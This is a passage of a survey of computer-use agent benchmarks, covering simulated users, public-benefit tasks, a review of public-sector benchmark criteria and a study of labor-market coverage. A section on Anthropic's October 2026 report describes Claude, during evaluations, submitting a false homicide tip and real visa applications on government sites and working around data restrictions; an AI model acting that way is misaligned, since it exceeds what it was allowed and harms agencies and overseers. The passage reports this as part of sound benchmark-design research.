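Early users may also phrase their requests in ways that are easier for agents to handle. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues had a language model play 44 users and reword 74 existing tasks, with four users assigned to each task. The agent could ask these users questions. Across nine models, the average partial score fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the simulated users.

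| Who asks | Average partial score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 68.9% |
| Experts in the field | 50.4% |
| Busy professionals with a deadline | 44.5% |
| Young adults | 41.4% |
| Older adults | 40.2% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, for example before sending a job offer, and the checker counted this as a failure. In 59.9% of these cases, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. The users were simulated, so the exact gaps between groups may not hold for real people.

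With every model, experts got better results than the other three groups. If OpenClaw's early users resemble these experts, agents may do worse for the people who come later, even on identical tasks. *MyPCBench* can't measure this because its designers lost the original wording when they worked from paraphrased posts and rewrote them. The choice of agent may also depend on who is asking. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked near the top with the original instructions, at 73.4%, but seventh of nine when older adults were asking.

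## Government and social policy: what agent benchmarks leave out

A designer might file three very different kinds of task under government or public policy. For example, a researcher may want to know how many households received CalFresh, California's food assistance program, last year. Somebody who has just lost a job may want to apply for it. A county caseworker has to decide whether that person qualifies.

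An agent that does one of these tasks well may do the others badly, and the mistakes have different consequences. A researcher can usually correct a wrong figure. An error in an application can leave a family without food assistance for a month, and an agent that misreads a rule for a caseworker may repeat the mistake with every applicant the rule affects.

Most public policy tasks in existing benchmarks are the kind a researcher would do. Agents' low policy scores on WebDS come from questions about published statistics, and WebRetriever's public service tasks require the agent to find a page. OSWorld 2.0 has a visa application portal, but only one of its 108 tasks requires it.

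### Finding help in Indiana

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the right service for someone, the step just before an application. In the United States, people can call 211, a free referral network, for help with food, housing or bills. Its specialists made 19 million referrals in 2025. The Notre Dame team took 3,971 services from Indiana's 211 directory and had a language model play the people who need them. The agent asks people for details such as their county, when they are free and what documents they have, then searches the directory and recommends a service for each need.

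Qwen3.7-Max did best, finding the right services in 67.5% of 240 conversations. But no model's searches matched all of the person's requirements more than 38.8% of the time. An agent that doesn't ask about documents may pick the right office by luck once, and the next time send someone to an office that turns them away.

The simulated people behaved in five ways, and this made a large difference.

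| Behavior | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Impatient | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Rambling | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Asks for something the agent can't do | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Contradicts themselves | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| **All** | **67.5%** | **64.2%** |

The team balanced the set so that each behavior makes up a fifth of the conversations. Real callers probably contradict themselves less often than that. Without the contradictory callers, GPT-5.4 would lead 75.5% to 74.0%. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better.

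The agent in *HoosierHelp* never opens a government portal or fills in a form. When a caller asks it to pay a utility bill that day, it can only find a service that helps with bills.

### Benefit rules and national portals

Other researchers have tested whether a model can apply eligibility rules. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, in which an agent receives the rules for a benefit and must decide whether a user qualifies. The agent questions the user and should ask as few questions as possible. In a simplified example, a training program accepts young people who are out of work, have registered for the military draft if required, and meet at least one of several further conditions, such as having been in foster care. Once the user confirms one of the further conditions, the agent can stop asking about the others.

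*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests something closer to an official's work. In each of its 225 scenarios, the model gets the text of the legislation and guidance, along with an applicant's details, and has to say whether the applicant meets the requirement and why. The instructions don't hint that the law may contain exemptions or alternative routes. One set of rules concerns spacecraft, so the scenarios test the reading of law in general more than social policy. The model also gets the applicant's details as a tidy list of fields, which a caseworker would first have to assemble from payslips and letters.

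*RADAR* (2026) sends agents to real government portals but scores the portals, not the agents. The agent searches in the country's main official language for a way to get a copy of a birth certificate, then rates the site on six measures. A site that blocks agents at the entrance with a CAPTCHA, or turns away foreign visitors, gets zero out of four for openness to agents. A site gets full marks for access to the service if the agent can confirm a route to starting the request, up to the login stage. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do after logging in.

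### Criteria from public administration research

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (January 2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues asked what a benchmark would need to be useful to a government office, then checked whether any existing one qualified.

The criteria come from seven established theories. The theory of street-level bureaucracy concerns frontline officials' discretion over individual cases and how computers shift it to the system. Another theory, from labor economics, divides jobs into tasks that a machine can take over or assist with. The other five cover digital-era governance, artificial discretion, government by algorithm, the spread of innovations, and the conditions under which organizations adopt technology.

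The paper refers to six criteria but scores papers under five headings. The first heading may combine two criteria, one for separate tasks and one for the links between them.

| Criterion | What the benchmark must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Test meaningful tasks that depend on one another | Offices pass work from one step to the next |
| Realistic | Use real tasks and data, in realistic proportions | Deciding cases takes up little of an official's time |
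| Public-sector-specific | Use tasks from government, or tasks under the same duties | Agencies have strict duties of fair procedure and documentation |
| Cost | Report what the agent costs to run | Costs can differ by orders of magnitude |
| Fairness | Compare results for different groups of people | The law and the public expect fair treatment |

Past failures are part of the reason for wanting realistic proportions. Studies of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and of MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, found that too much attention went to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it. By this standard, a test like *Confidently Wrong* is too narrow because it covers only the decision.

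Rystrøm and colleagues also considered robustness, meaning whether results stay the same when conditions change. They left it out because benchmark papers define it in too many ways.

### How a model screened 1,300 papers

The team searched the preprint server arXiv and the proceedings of major machine learning conferences for papers with the keywords "LLM", "Benchmark" and "Agent". Removing duplicates left 1,312 papers according to the methods section, or 1,304 according to the introduction. An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, screened them for new benchmarks that test agents. The team then used a model to label the papers against each criterion.

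To check the model's labels, the researchers read 54 papers, two to a paper. They revised their definitions three times and adjusted the model's instructions until its labels were close enough to their own. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 100% is perfect and zero is what chance would produce. It also gives the share of papers that met each criterion according to the researchers and according to the model.

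| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model | Met, according to people | Met, according to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 62.6% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 73.3% | 57.7% | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public-sector-specific | 73.2% | 79.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 64.4% | 100.0% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 47.8% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

On three criteria, the model seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other, probably because the team kept only the labels both readers agreed on, which removes the hardest cases. The sample was also small. The model's percentages are all consistent with a sample of 33 papers, so the model must have found only two that reported cost, and perfect agreement on so few is weak evidence.

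### No benchmark met every criterion

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reports cost | 20.7% |
| Reports fairness | 1.9% |
| Reports neither | 77.6% |
| Reports both | One paper |
| Process-based and specific to the public sector | Eight benchmarks |
| Meets all the criteria | None |

The eight benchmarks cover courts, climate finance, logistics and security. None of these fields includes claiming a benefit, paying tax or applying for a visa.

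Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that designers choose domains based on technical ease, the habits of computer science and the data they can get. They don't test this hypothesis, but it fits the choices designers made in the benchmarks described earlier. The Mind2Web team left out websites with access problems, and the CUA-World team left out programs that need an online account. Either rule would exclude most benefits portals, even if the designers thought benefits were important.

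The researchers acknowledge that the model's labels are imperfect but argue that the main result holds because the human readers were generally stricter than the model. The readers were stricter on the process-based and realistic criteria, but they were more lenient on public-sector relevance, accepting 23.5% of the papers compared with the model's 15.2%. The model may therefore have missed some government benchmarks, and the count of eight could be too low. The finding that no benchmark meets every criterion is more secure, since only one paper in the collection reported both cost and fairness.

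BeNYfits had been public for almost a year when the review came out, but the review does not list public benefits among its fields. BeNYfits may have been left out because the screening instructions excluded papers whose main contribution was a method, or because the screening model did not count a single eligibility decision as a process.

Some of the criteria are also harder for a designer to meet than others. Anyone who runs a benchmark can record what the agent cost, so a missing cost figure is easy to fix. Finding realistic government tasks is much harder. The paper suggests using the criteria as a guide to how much a public agency can learn from a score, and says that general benchmarks of office work can still be informative.

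### What makes public services hard to test on

A benefits portal usually requires applicants to identify themselves before it shows anything useful. A tester can't invent a claimant on the real site without giving false information to the government. Using a real claimant's account would raise the same privacy and reset problems as using a real person's bank account.

Many government form submissions are binding. An agent can put concert tickets in a basket and stop before paying, but an application form consists mostly of statements that the applicant is responsible for. If the test ends before the agent submits the form, it can't show whether the agent would have noticed a mistake on the final page. If the agent does submit it, an official may have to deal with a false claim.

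Officials work from private case files containing medical letters, bank statements and family histories, which no agency could publish as a test set. Invented files avoid the privacy problem, but they tend not to reproduce the missing pages and contradictory dates that make real cases slow.

The rules are local and detailed. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reproduces some CalFresh income rules. Strike benefits count as unearned income, but pay for picketing doesn't. If a sponsor has signed certain immigration forms for a noncitizen, part of the sponsor's income may count too. Some households have to report when their income rises above 130% of the federal poverty level, which in an August 2019 notice was $1,354 a month for a person living alone. The poverty level changes every year, so a stored dollar figure would soon be wrong. Knowing these rules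 perfectly may also not help an agent handle housing benefit in Britain.

### Fair as well as correct

An agent can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat one of them worse. Suppose it decides 100 welfare claims from each group and gets 90 right in both. If all ten errors in the first group are wrongful approvals and all ten in the second are wrongful refusals, only people in the second group are denied benefits they qualify for.

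Even a simple gap in accuracy takes a lot of cases to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the agent is right 90% of the time for one group and 85% for the other, n is about 680. Most benchmarks described so far have fewer cases than that in total, and comparing four groups would require about 2,700.

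An approach that takes less work is to present the same facts more than once and change only how the person writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) covers eligibility for 50 US government benefits, with requirements taken from the government's website. Two people with the same income and family circumstances should get the same answer however they phrase the question, so any consistent difference is a warning sign. This method can't detect unfairness that comes from the facts themselves, for example if an agent handles irregular earnings badly and one group has irregular earnings more often.

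Rystrøm and colleagues point out that in some settings every group should get equally good results, while in others it matters more that no group falls below a minimum standard. A benchmark designer has to choose between these measures, and the choice is partly political.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Agents sometimes submit forms to real public services during tests that nobody meant to involve the government. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took actions it should not have on real websites. These actions included submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data. Federal, state or local U.S. government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies and the White House.

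The best-documented case is from Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form to say it might have information about one of them. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

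Inventing tasks for web pages and then performing them is also a common way to build a benchmark. Mind2Web's workers did much the same in 2023, but with fake clicks instead of real submissions. That precaution would have stopped the tip, but it would also have hidden what happens after a submission, which is much of what a test of public services needs to measure.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) also reports 20 visa applications on the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found out.

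*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House began requiring AI companies to report such incidents. Cutting access seems sensible, but a company without it can't run benchmarks like Online-Mind2Web internally, and the self-hosted alternatives contain hardly any government services. For a while at least, developers may know less about how their agents behave on public websites, although customers will go on using agents there.

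### What a self-hosted portal would solve

Testers could remove the danger of false claims by running a copy of a benefits portal on their own machines, as long as the agent stayed inside the copy. They could invent several hundred applicants, each with payslips and a family, and let agents submit as many applications as the test needed. The same portal could have a caseworker's side, where the agent would examine applications, request missing documents and write decisions. That would come close to the linked process that Rystrøm and colleagues want.

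A simulated portal would make fairness much easier to measure, because the designer could create pairs of applicants who differ in only one respect. Fixing the date inside the portal would keep the rules from changing. To produce the correct answers, the designer could use the method from *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, in which a language model translates eligibility rules into formal logic that a program can check. People would still have to review the translation, because one misread clause could make the benchmark's answers wrong for hundreds of applicants.

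Researchers who copy a government portal for a benchmark may have to guess what the pages behind its login look like. A government agency could help by lending a test version of its own system, which would probably be more realistic than even the most careful imitation. The copy could include a simulated identity check, but passing it wouldn't show that an agent can get through the real one, or that it should be allowed to. One portal would also cover only one country's rules at one time.

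Officials have some discretion, so two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether someone had a good reason for missing an appointment. A benchmark with one correct answer per case has to leave such cases out or treat them as clear-cut. These may be the cases where an agent's judgment matters most to the applicant.

A simulated government portal is the only safe way to test an agent on submitting a claim, but the January 2026 review might not count such a test as realistic. The model that labeled the papers was instructed not to count performance tests in simulated environments as realistic tasks, a rule that would exclude this test if applied strictly.

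The copy also has to be the only portal the agent can reach. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agent filed the visa applications after practice environments failed to load. No other account gives this detail, so it warrants some caution, but the mistake is easy to imagine. An agent told to apply for a visa could find the practice site down, search for the application page, and reach the real one. Renaming the copy, as the OSWorld 2.0 team did with its web services, makes this less likely, but blocking the test machine's internet access is safer.

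## How much of human work 43 agent benchmarks cover

Rystrøm and colleagues compared benchmarks with the needs of government offices. A March 2026 study by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared them with the whole US labor market. It matched 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to lists of occupations and skills. The benchmarks include OSWorld, WebArena, Mind2Web and WebVoyager, and many that test programming, science or planning. Together they covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. Both figures make the coverage look more thorough than it is, because a single task seems to be enough for a domain to count as covered.

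### Two lists of work

The study's domains are O\*NET's job families, which match the 23 major groups of the SOC. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or physical. According to a DeepLearning.AI article, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, 5,806 of the tasks are computer-based.

For skills, the team used O\*NET's 41 general activities. They fall into four groups: taking in information, mental processes, producing work output, and interacting with others.

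A language model then matched benchmark tasks to every domain and skill that applied. Checking how a company has categorized its expenses, for example, counts as office support as well as business and finance work. The model placed 77.1% of the tasks in at least two domains but only 8.5% in more than three. About 27% of the tasks required a single skill, and 32.6% required four or more.

### Sampling and the human check

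To save money, the team mapped only a sample of a little over 10,000 tasks. It drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when a new batch raised coverage by less than 0.1%. The sample included every task from most small benchmarks and about 300 tasks from most of the larger ones.

A sample of 300 can easily miss a rare kind of work. If one task in 300 in a large benchmark is legal, the chance that the sample contains no legal task is

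(1 − 1/300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To check the stopping rule, the researchers shuffled each sample 500 times and recorded how soon they would have stopped. They also estimated how much each sample had missed, using Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet:

estimated total = categories seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If a sample contains nine categories, with four seen once and two seen twice, the estimated total is 13, so the sample includes about 69% of that total.

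| Benchmark | Tasks in sample | Average tasks before stopping | Domains found | Skills found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld | 390 | 371 | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| WebArena | 300 | 273 | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Mind2Web | 300 | 182 | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| WebVoyager | 300 | 110 | 72.2% | 67.4% |

These percentages appear to describe how completely the sample represents its own benchmark, not how much of the labor market the benchmark covers. OSWorld covers only 30.4% of the labor market's domains. TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, reaches 95.4% for domains after an average of eight tasks, probably because its tasks are so alike that further tasks add little.

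Three graduate students checked the model's labels on up to 20 tasks per benchmark. They agreed with 92% of the domain labels and 93% of the skill labels. Agreement would probably have been lower if the students had labeled the tasks from scratch. Some disagreements had no clear answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work because of its subject or as computing because it requires programming.

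An error rate of 7% or 8% hardly affects a comparison between thousands of computing tasks and hundreds of management tasks, but it matters more when measuring coverage. If the model wrongly labeled one task in 1,000 as legal, a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of containing at least one such mistake, which could be enough to make legal work count as covered.

### Where the tasks are concentrated

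The first three columns of figures come from the study's chart and the DeepLearning.AI article, and the last two are calculated from them. Pay is the number of workers multiplied by the median wage.

| Job family | Benchmark tasks | Workers | Total pay | Tasks per million workers | Tasks per $1 billion of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | $564 billion | 1,658 | 15.3 |
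| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | $870 billion | 175 | 3.7 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 million | $1,326 billion | 61 | 0.5 |

Computing has about 27 times as many tasks per worker as management.

The study puts computing at 7.6% of US employment, and the team's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, accordingly places the other 92.4% outside computing. The 7.6% figure looks too high. Computing's share is 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), and the worker counts in the table also imply about 3.4%. The study may have counted only digital work in its total. Using all employment would more than double the mismatch and so strengthen the team's argument.

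Some of the neglected fields are highly digital, so physical work can't explain why the benchmarks neglect them. The next table combines the study's figures, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, with the official employment shares.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
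| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Management is clearly underrepresented. Legal work is too, but a benchmark with 300 tasks in exact proportion to employment would still have only two or three legal ones. That is too few for a useful score, so a benchmark meant to measure legal work needs a larger share of legal tasks than the legal share of jobs.

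The task shares are somewhat uncertain because they don't match the task counts. If 676 management tasks were 1.4% of the total, computing's share would be only about 18%. But *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as finding that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects like mathematics and coding. If that were computing's share, management's would be about 3%, which is still less than half its share of employment.

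The pattern for skills is similar. "Working with Computers" has 6,840 tasks, while guiding subordinates and developing teams have none. The study assigns working with computers 2.4% of employment, which is not the share of workers who use a computer. If the team divided each job among all the skills it requires, an even split among 41 skills would give each one 2.4%. Computer work is therefore about average by this measure, but the benchmarks give it far more than an average share of tasks.

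Zora Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration on programming to convenience, since designers favor work that is easy to specify and check. One could also defend the concentration because programming is what people use agents for. In an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls. But agents may be popular with programmers partly because developers have spent years improving them on programming benchmarks.

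### How one legal task raises coverage

Nearly all the coverage figures in the study are multiples of 1/23 or 1/41, the numbers of job families and skills. OSWorld's 30.4% is 7 of 23 families. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of documents, spreadsheets and other work that professionals produce, has the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with 47.8% of domains (11 of 23) and 58.5% of skills (24 of 41). The totals for all 43 benchmarks are 13 of 23 and 35 of 41. The figures fit a very simple formula:

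coverage = families with at least one task / 23

Suppose OSWorld has no legal tasks, and its designers add one in which the agent opens a lease and finds the notice period. Coverage rises from 7/23 (30.4%) to 8/23 (34.8%). If they then add 500 difficult tasks about contracts, wills and court filings, coverage stays at 34.8%.

The DeepLearning.AI article describes GDPval's 47.8% as a share of work activities. GDPval would then have to cover about 2,775 of the 5,806 computer-based activities, or more than 12 for each of its 220 tasks. The figure is far more likely to come from the family count.

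Wan and colleagues point out that GDPval includes only 44 of O\*NET's 1,016 occupations, or 4.3%. They produced test questions for all 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities. Real conversations with chatbots supplied at least 50 questions each for only 143 of these activities, or 6.9%, so a language model had to write questions for most of the others. They estimate that their questions cost under $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. But the questions test a chatbot's written answers, not whether an agent can operate software, and Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's tasks to be of higher quality.

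A benchmark can include an occupation but test only a few of its activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that its 114 questions for economists cover two of the occupation's ten relevant activities. More questions about those two would make the score more precise but no more representative of an economist's job.

A count of families also ignores how unevenly the tasks are spread. The formula used earlier for CUA-World's weights can show this. If computing has 39.7% of the benchmarking effort and the other 12 covered families share the rest equally, the effective number of families is

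1 / (0.397² + 12 × 0.05025²) ≈ 5.3

The 13 covered families are equivalent to about five at most. That limit assumes an equal split among the other 12, but the real split is uneven, so the actual number is lower.

### Unpaid tasks and difficulty

The SOC covers only paid work, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles* exclude occupations unique to volunteers, so the study's domains don't include leisure or household errands. But if the model matches a personal task, such as buying oneself a concert ticket, to the work of a concierge, the task still adds to the coverage of personal service jobs. A benchmark of household errands could therefore appear to cover several professions without testing any of them properly.

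Coverage doesn't measure difficulty either. Finding a notice period and negotiating a lease would both count as legal work. The team analyzed difficulty separately, by dividing records of agents' runs into a hierarchy of steps. A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains, and an agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which its success rate still meets a chosen threshold:

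autonomy = max {k : success rate at complexity k ≥ H}

If the threshold H is 80% and an agent succeeds on 90% of three-step tasks, 82% of four-step tasks and 60% of longer tasks, its autonomy is 4. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks in the benchmarks had a complexity of six or less. Even in software engineering, success fell sharply as complexity rose. The runs came from older agents, so these results are better evidence of how simple the tasks are than of what agents can do in late 2026.

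The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty. One of the study's examples at level 8 is trying to find instructions in a README file, while a level 7 example is correcting a script after inspecting the structure of a data file. Deciding whether someone had a good reason for missing a benefits appointment might take very few steps and still be hard.

### What designers should do about it

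Zora Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers either cover neglected digital fields such as management and law or aim for breadth across domains, and that they test more skills that involve other people. They also want tasks to be more realistic and complex, and preferably written by humans. If a model generates the tasks, they want it to start from combinations of domains and skills that occur in real jobs. Finally, they recommend scoring intermediate steps, and suggest deriving the checkpoints from recorded human demonstrations, which is less work than writing each one by hand.

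A benchmark could nominally satisfy the first recommendation with one token task per family, which would give it 100% coverage by the study's measure. CUA-World and *Agents' Last Exam*, which came out later, are more serious attempts at breadth, but each still has few tasks in many of its fields. The other two recommendations help to prevent token coverage, because a realistic legal task with several checkpoints takes much more work to create than a question about a notice period.

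Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, consider a label like "legal" too broad for a score in the first place, because one occupation includes many different activities. Labels such as "retrieval" are too narrow, and "browser task" reveals little about what work the agent did. They propose 18 activities between these levels, including analysis, advising, inspection and record-keeping, which they derived from O\*NET's task statements. A benchmark report would name the activity and fill in three more fields. For the invented lease task, the report might look like this:

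| Field | Lease task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Record-keeping (retrieving a fact from a record) |
| Tested setting | One lease, already open, with no client to question |
| Required work product | The notice period |
| Evaluated result | Whether the answer matches the stored number |

Nobody reading this would take a high score as evidence that the agent can advise a tenant.

Hua and colleagues found that the last two fields often differ. They examined APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark in which one task is to write a script that uploads a particular file of user records. One altered script uploaded only the first row, and another scrambled every email address. Both passed all six tests, because the tests never compared the uploaded records with the originals. Of 25 tasks of this type, 13 had tests that would accept a result with some of the required content wrong. In one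 of these 13, a script passed all 14 tests by uploading an empty table without opening the helpdesk system it was supposed to read.

Human-written tasks can have the same problem. In one GDPval task, the agent has to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants. The instructions require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public scoring guide doesn't check this. GDPval also has experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, and they may notice if the tool leaves out some types. Approvals and record-keeping after the tool is finished aren't part of the task, so Hua and colleagues don't fault the benchmark for leaving them out, though this does limit what the score can show.

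The two approaches are compatible, since the study of 43 benchmarks is useful for deciding where new tests are needed and the four fields help a reader judge what an existing test measures. Hua and colleagues haven't yet tested whether filling in the fields leads designers to build better benchmarks.

Their list of activities also has gaps. They started with occupations that require at least a medium amount of preparation, then removed tasks that were mainly physical work, performing or routine clerical work. Office and administrative support is the largest job family in the United States, at 11.4% of employment, and much of its work involves the forms and records that computer-use agents are supposed to handle. The choice of 18 activities was also partly a judgment, since earlier rounds of grouping produced 38, 39 and 16. A benchmark that included nine of the 18 would cover half of the final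 list, but the same tasks could cover a different share of the earlier lists.

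## What the selection methods have in common and where they differ

Ten of the benchmarks described so far start from very different principles, but the tasks their designers left out have a lot in common.

| Benchmark | Basis of selection | Domains | Tasks | Environment | Checker | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Popular US websites in everyday categories | 5, with 31 subdomains | 2,350 | Saved pages | Comparison with recorded actions | Sites with access problems |
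| Online-Mind2Web | Mostly Mind2Web tasks, kept or rewritten | Mostly as in Mind2Web | 300 | Live websites | People or a model | Sites with strong bot protection |
| WebArena | The team's browser histories | 4 main kinds of site | 812 | Self-hosted copies | Program, with a model for some answers | Services without open-source software |
| WebDS | Expert interviews, then public data sites | 10 | 870 | Live sites or copies | Reference answers and a model | Data that isn't public |
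| OSWorld | Common programs and popular help requests | 5 groups of programs | 369 | Virtual machine | Program | Most licensed software |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly the annotators' own proposals | 7 | 108 | Virtual machine with self-hosted services | Checkpoints on the result | Real online accounts |
| CUA-World | Estimated economic value of software | 22 occupation groups | 12,103, plus 200 long ones | Installed programs | Model with a checklist | Programs that cost money or need an online account |
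| Agents' Last Exam | Official list of occupations | 13 | 1,490 | Virtual machine | Comparison with an expert's result | Work without a checkable result |
| OS-MAP | Statistics on app use | 6 | 416 | Virtual machine | Program | Real accounts |
| MyPCBench | Requests to a personal assistant | No fixed list, 17 apps | 184 | Self-hosted apps | Model | Requests that need any other app |

The ten benchmarks are also less independent than they appear in the table. OS-MAP took 255 of its tasks from OSWorld, three quarters of Online-Mind2Web's tasks derive from Mind2Web, and OSWorld took 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. If an agent already does well on OSWorld, a good score on OS-MAP adds little evidence of its ability.

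### Four conditions every task has to meet

Whatever principle benchmark designers state for choosing tasks, they can keep a task only if they can host or access the software, check the result, repeat the test later and run it without harming anyone.

For *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal and colleagues had three reviewers independently check whether each of OSWorld's 369 tasks required a live public service, which might change or block the agent. They kept only the 295 tasks that all three reviewers agreed did not need one, which removed one task in five. OSWorld's designers had already picked these tasks to run on a test machine, so the same check would presumably remove a far larger share of everything people do on their computers in a week.

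The conditions also compound. Suppose a designer starts with 100 shopping tasks and 100 tasks about public benefits. A shopping task has a 90% chance of meeting each of the four conditions, and a benefits task has a 50% chance. If the conditions are independent, the numbers left are

shopping: 100 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 66

benefits: 100 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 6

Benefits tasks fall from half of the total to 9%. In practice the loss would be smaller because the conditions overlap. For example, a single login page can make a task hard to reach, hard to repeat and risky. But the designer could still lose most of a domain without deciding to exclude it.

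Public benefits, banking and medical care do badly on nearly every condition, because real accounts are private, a copy has to imitate pages behind a login, and submitting a form has consequences. Other domains fail mainly on one condition. Streaming services are hard to host because their catalogs are licensed, and ticket sellers are hard to reach because they block bots. News and prices change too often for a stored answer to stay correct, and much creative and advisory work has no single result to check. Shopping has few of these problems. Product pages are public, anyone can install shop software, and an agent can empty the basket afterward. This is probably one reason shopping appears in so many benchmarks.

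The methods differ in what they leave out. Benchmarks on live websites omit actions such as bookings, self-hosted ones omit any site that nobody has rebuilt, and desktop ones omit much of the commercial online software that offices use. The stated selection principle, whether wages, traffic or users' requests, then applies only to what remains. CUA-World, for example, uses a free substitute for the Bloomberg Terminal.

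A benchmark designer who wants to include risky tasks on live websites might add a guard, a second model meant to stop the agent before it does anything harmful. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognize risky actions. Its annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a basket is low-risk, while posting a public review, sending an email and scheduling a test drive are high-risk. The leading models of the time missed more than 40% of the high-risk actions, and a small model trained for the purpose missed 24%.

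Newer models may well be better guards, but even a perfect guard would leave the same gap as Mind2Web's fake clicks.

Zheng and colleagues found that their trained guards performed especially poorly in domains missing from the training data. Mind2Web's early models, by contrast, did no worse in an unfamiliar category than on an unfamiliar website. The domain may matter more when a model has to predict what a button will do than when it has to find the right button.

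A benchmark can also include a domain but leave out much of what people do there. *GTA*, Huang and colleagues' project that generates web tasks automatically, includes government websites such as that of Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles, but excludes logins, transactions and form-filling, partly for ethical and security reasons. It can therefore test whether an agent can look up the rules for a driving license, but not whether the agent can renew one.

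### What "entertainment" covers

Tasks under the same label, such as entertainment, can differ a lot. Zheng and colleagues define entertainment websites as those "designed to amuse or relax users", such as streaming platforms and gaming sites. In *RealWebAssist* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spoken instructions, the label mostly means going out. Of the 65 websites in its published list, 32 count as entertainment. These include Ticketmaster, StubHub, Broadway.com and several music festivals, but no film or music streaming services.

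Ye and colleagues recruited ten people on a US university campus, with an average age of 20. Each spent 40 minutes telling an experimenter what to do on a computer, and the recordings became the test. The participants worked from a list of 107 tasks, more than 30 of which involve tickets or events, such as a rugby match in Dublin or a "silent disco". GPT-4o wrote the first draft of the list, which the researchers then filtered. The emphasis on tickets may therefore reflect the kind of web task a language model tends to generate as much as what students do for fun.

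The labels can be odd in other ways. For example, RealWebAssist lists the Library of Congress under travel planning, presumably because a participant was planning a visit.

The next table adds the other benchmarks that have tasks related to entertainment. WebDS labels its tasks as music and sport instead.

| Benchmark | Typical task | What the agent mainly has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Find a film or song | Search and filter |
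| RealWebAssist | Choose seats for a show | Compare dates, seats and prices |
| GTA | Compare two players' career statistics | Combine facts from several pages |
| WebDS | Measure how much the tempo of hit songs varies | Collect and analyze data |
| OS-MAP | Resize a video display | Operate a player |
| Agents' Last Exam | Turn a recording into a printed score | Use professional software |

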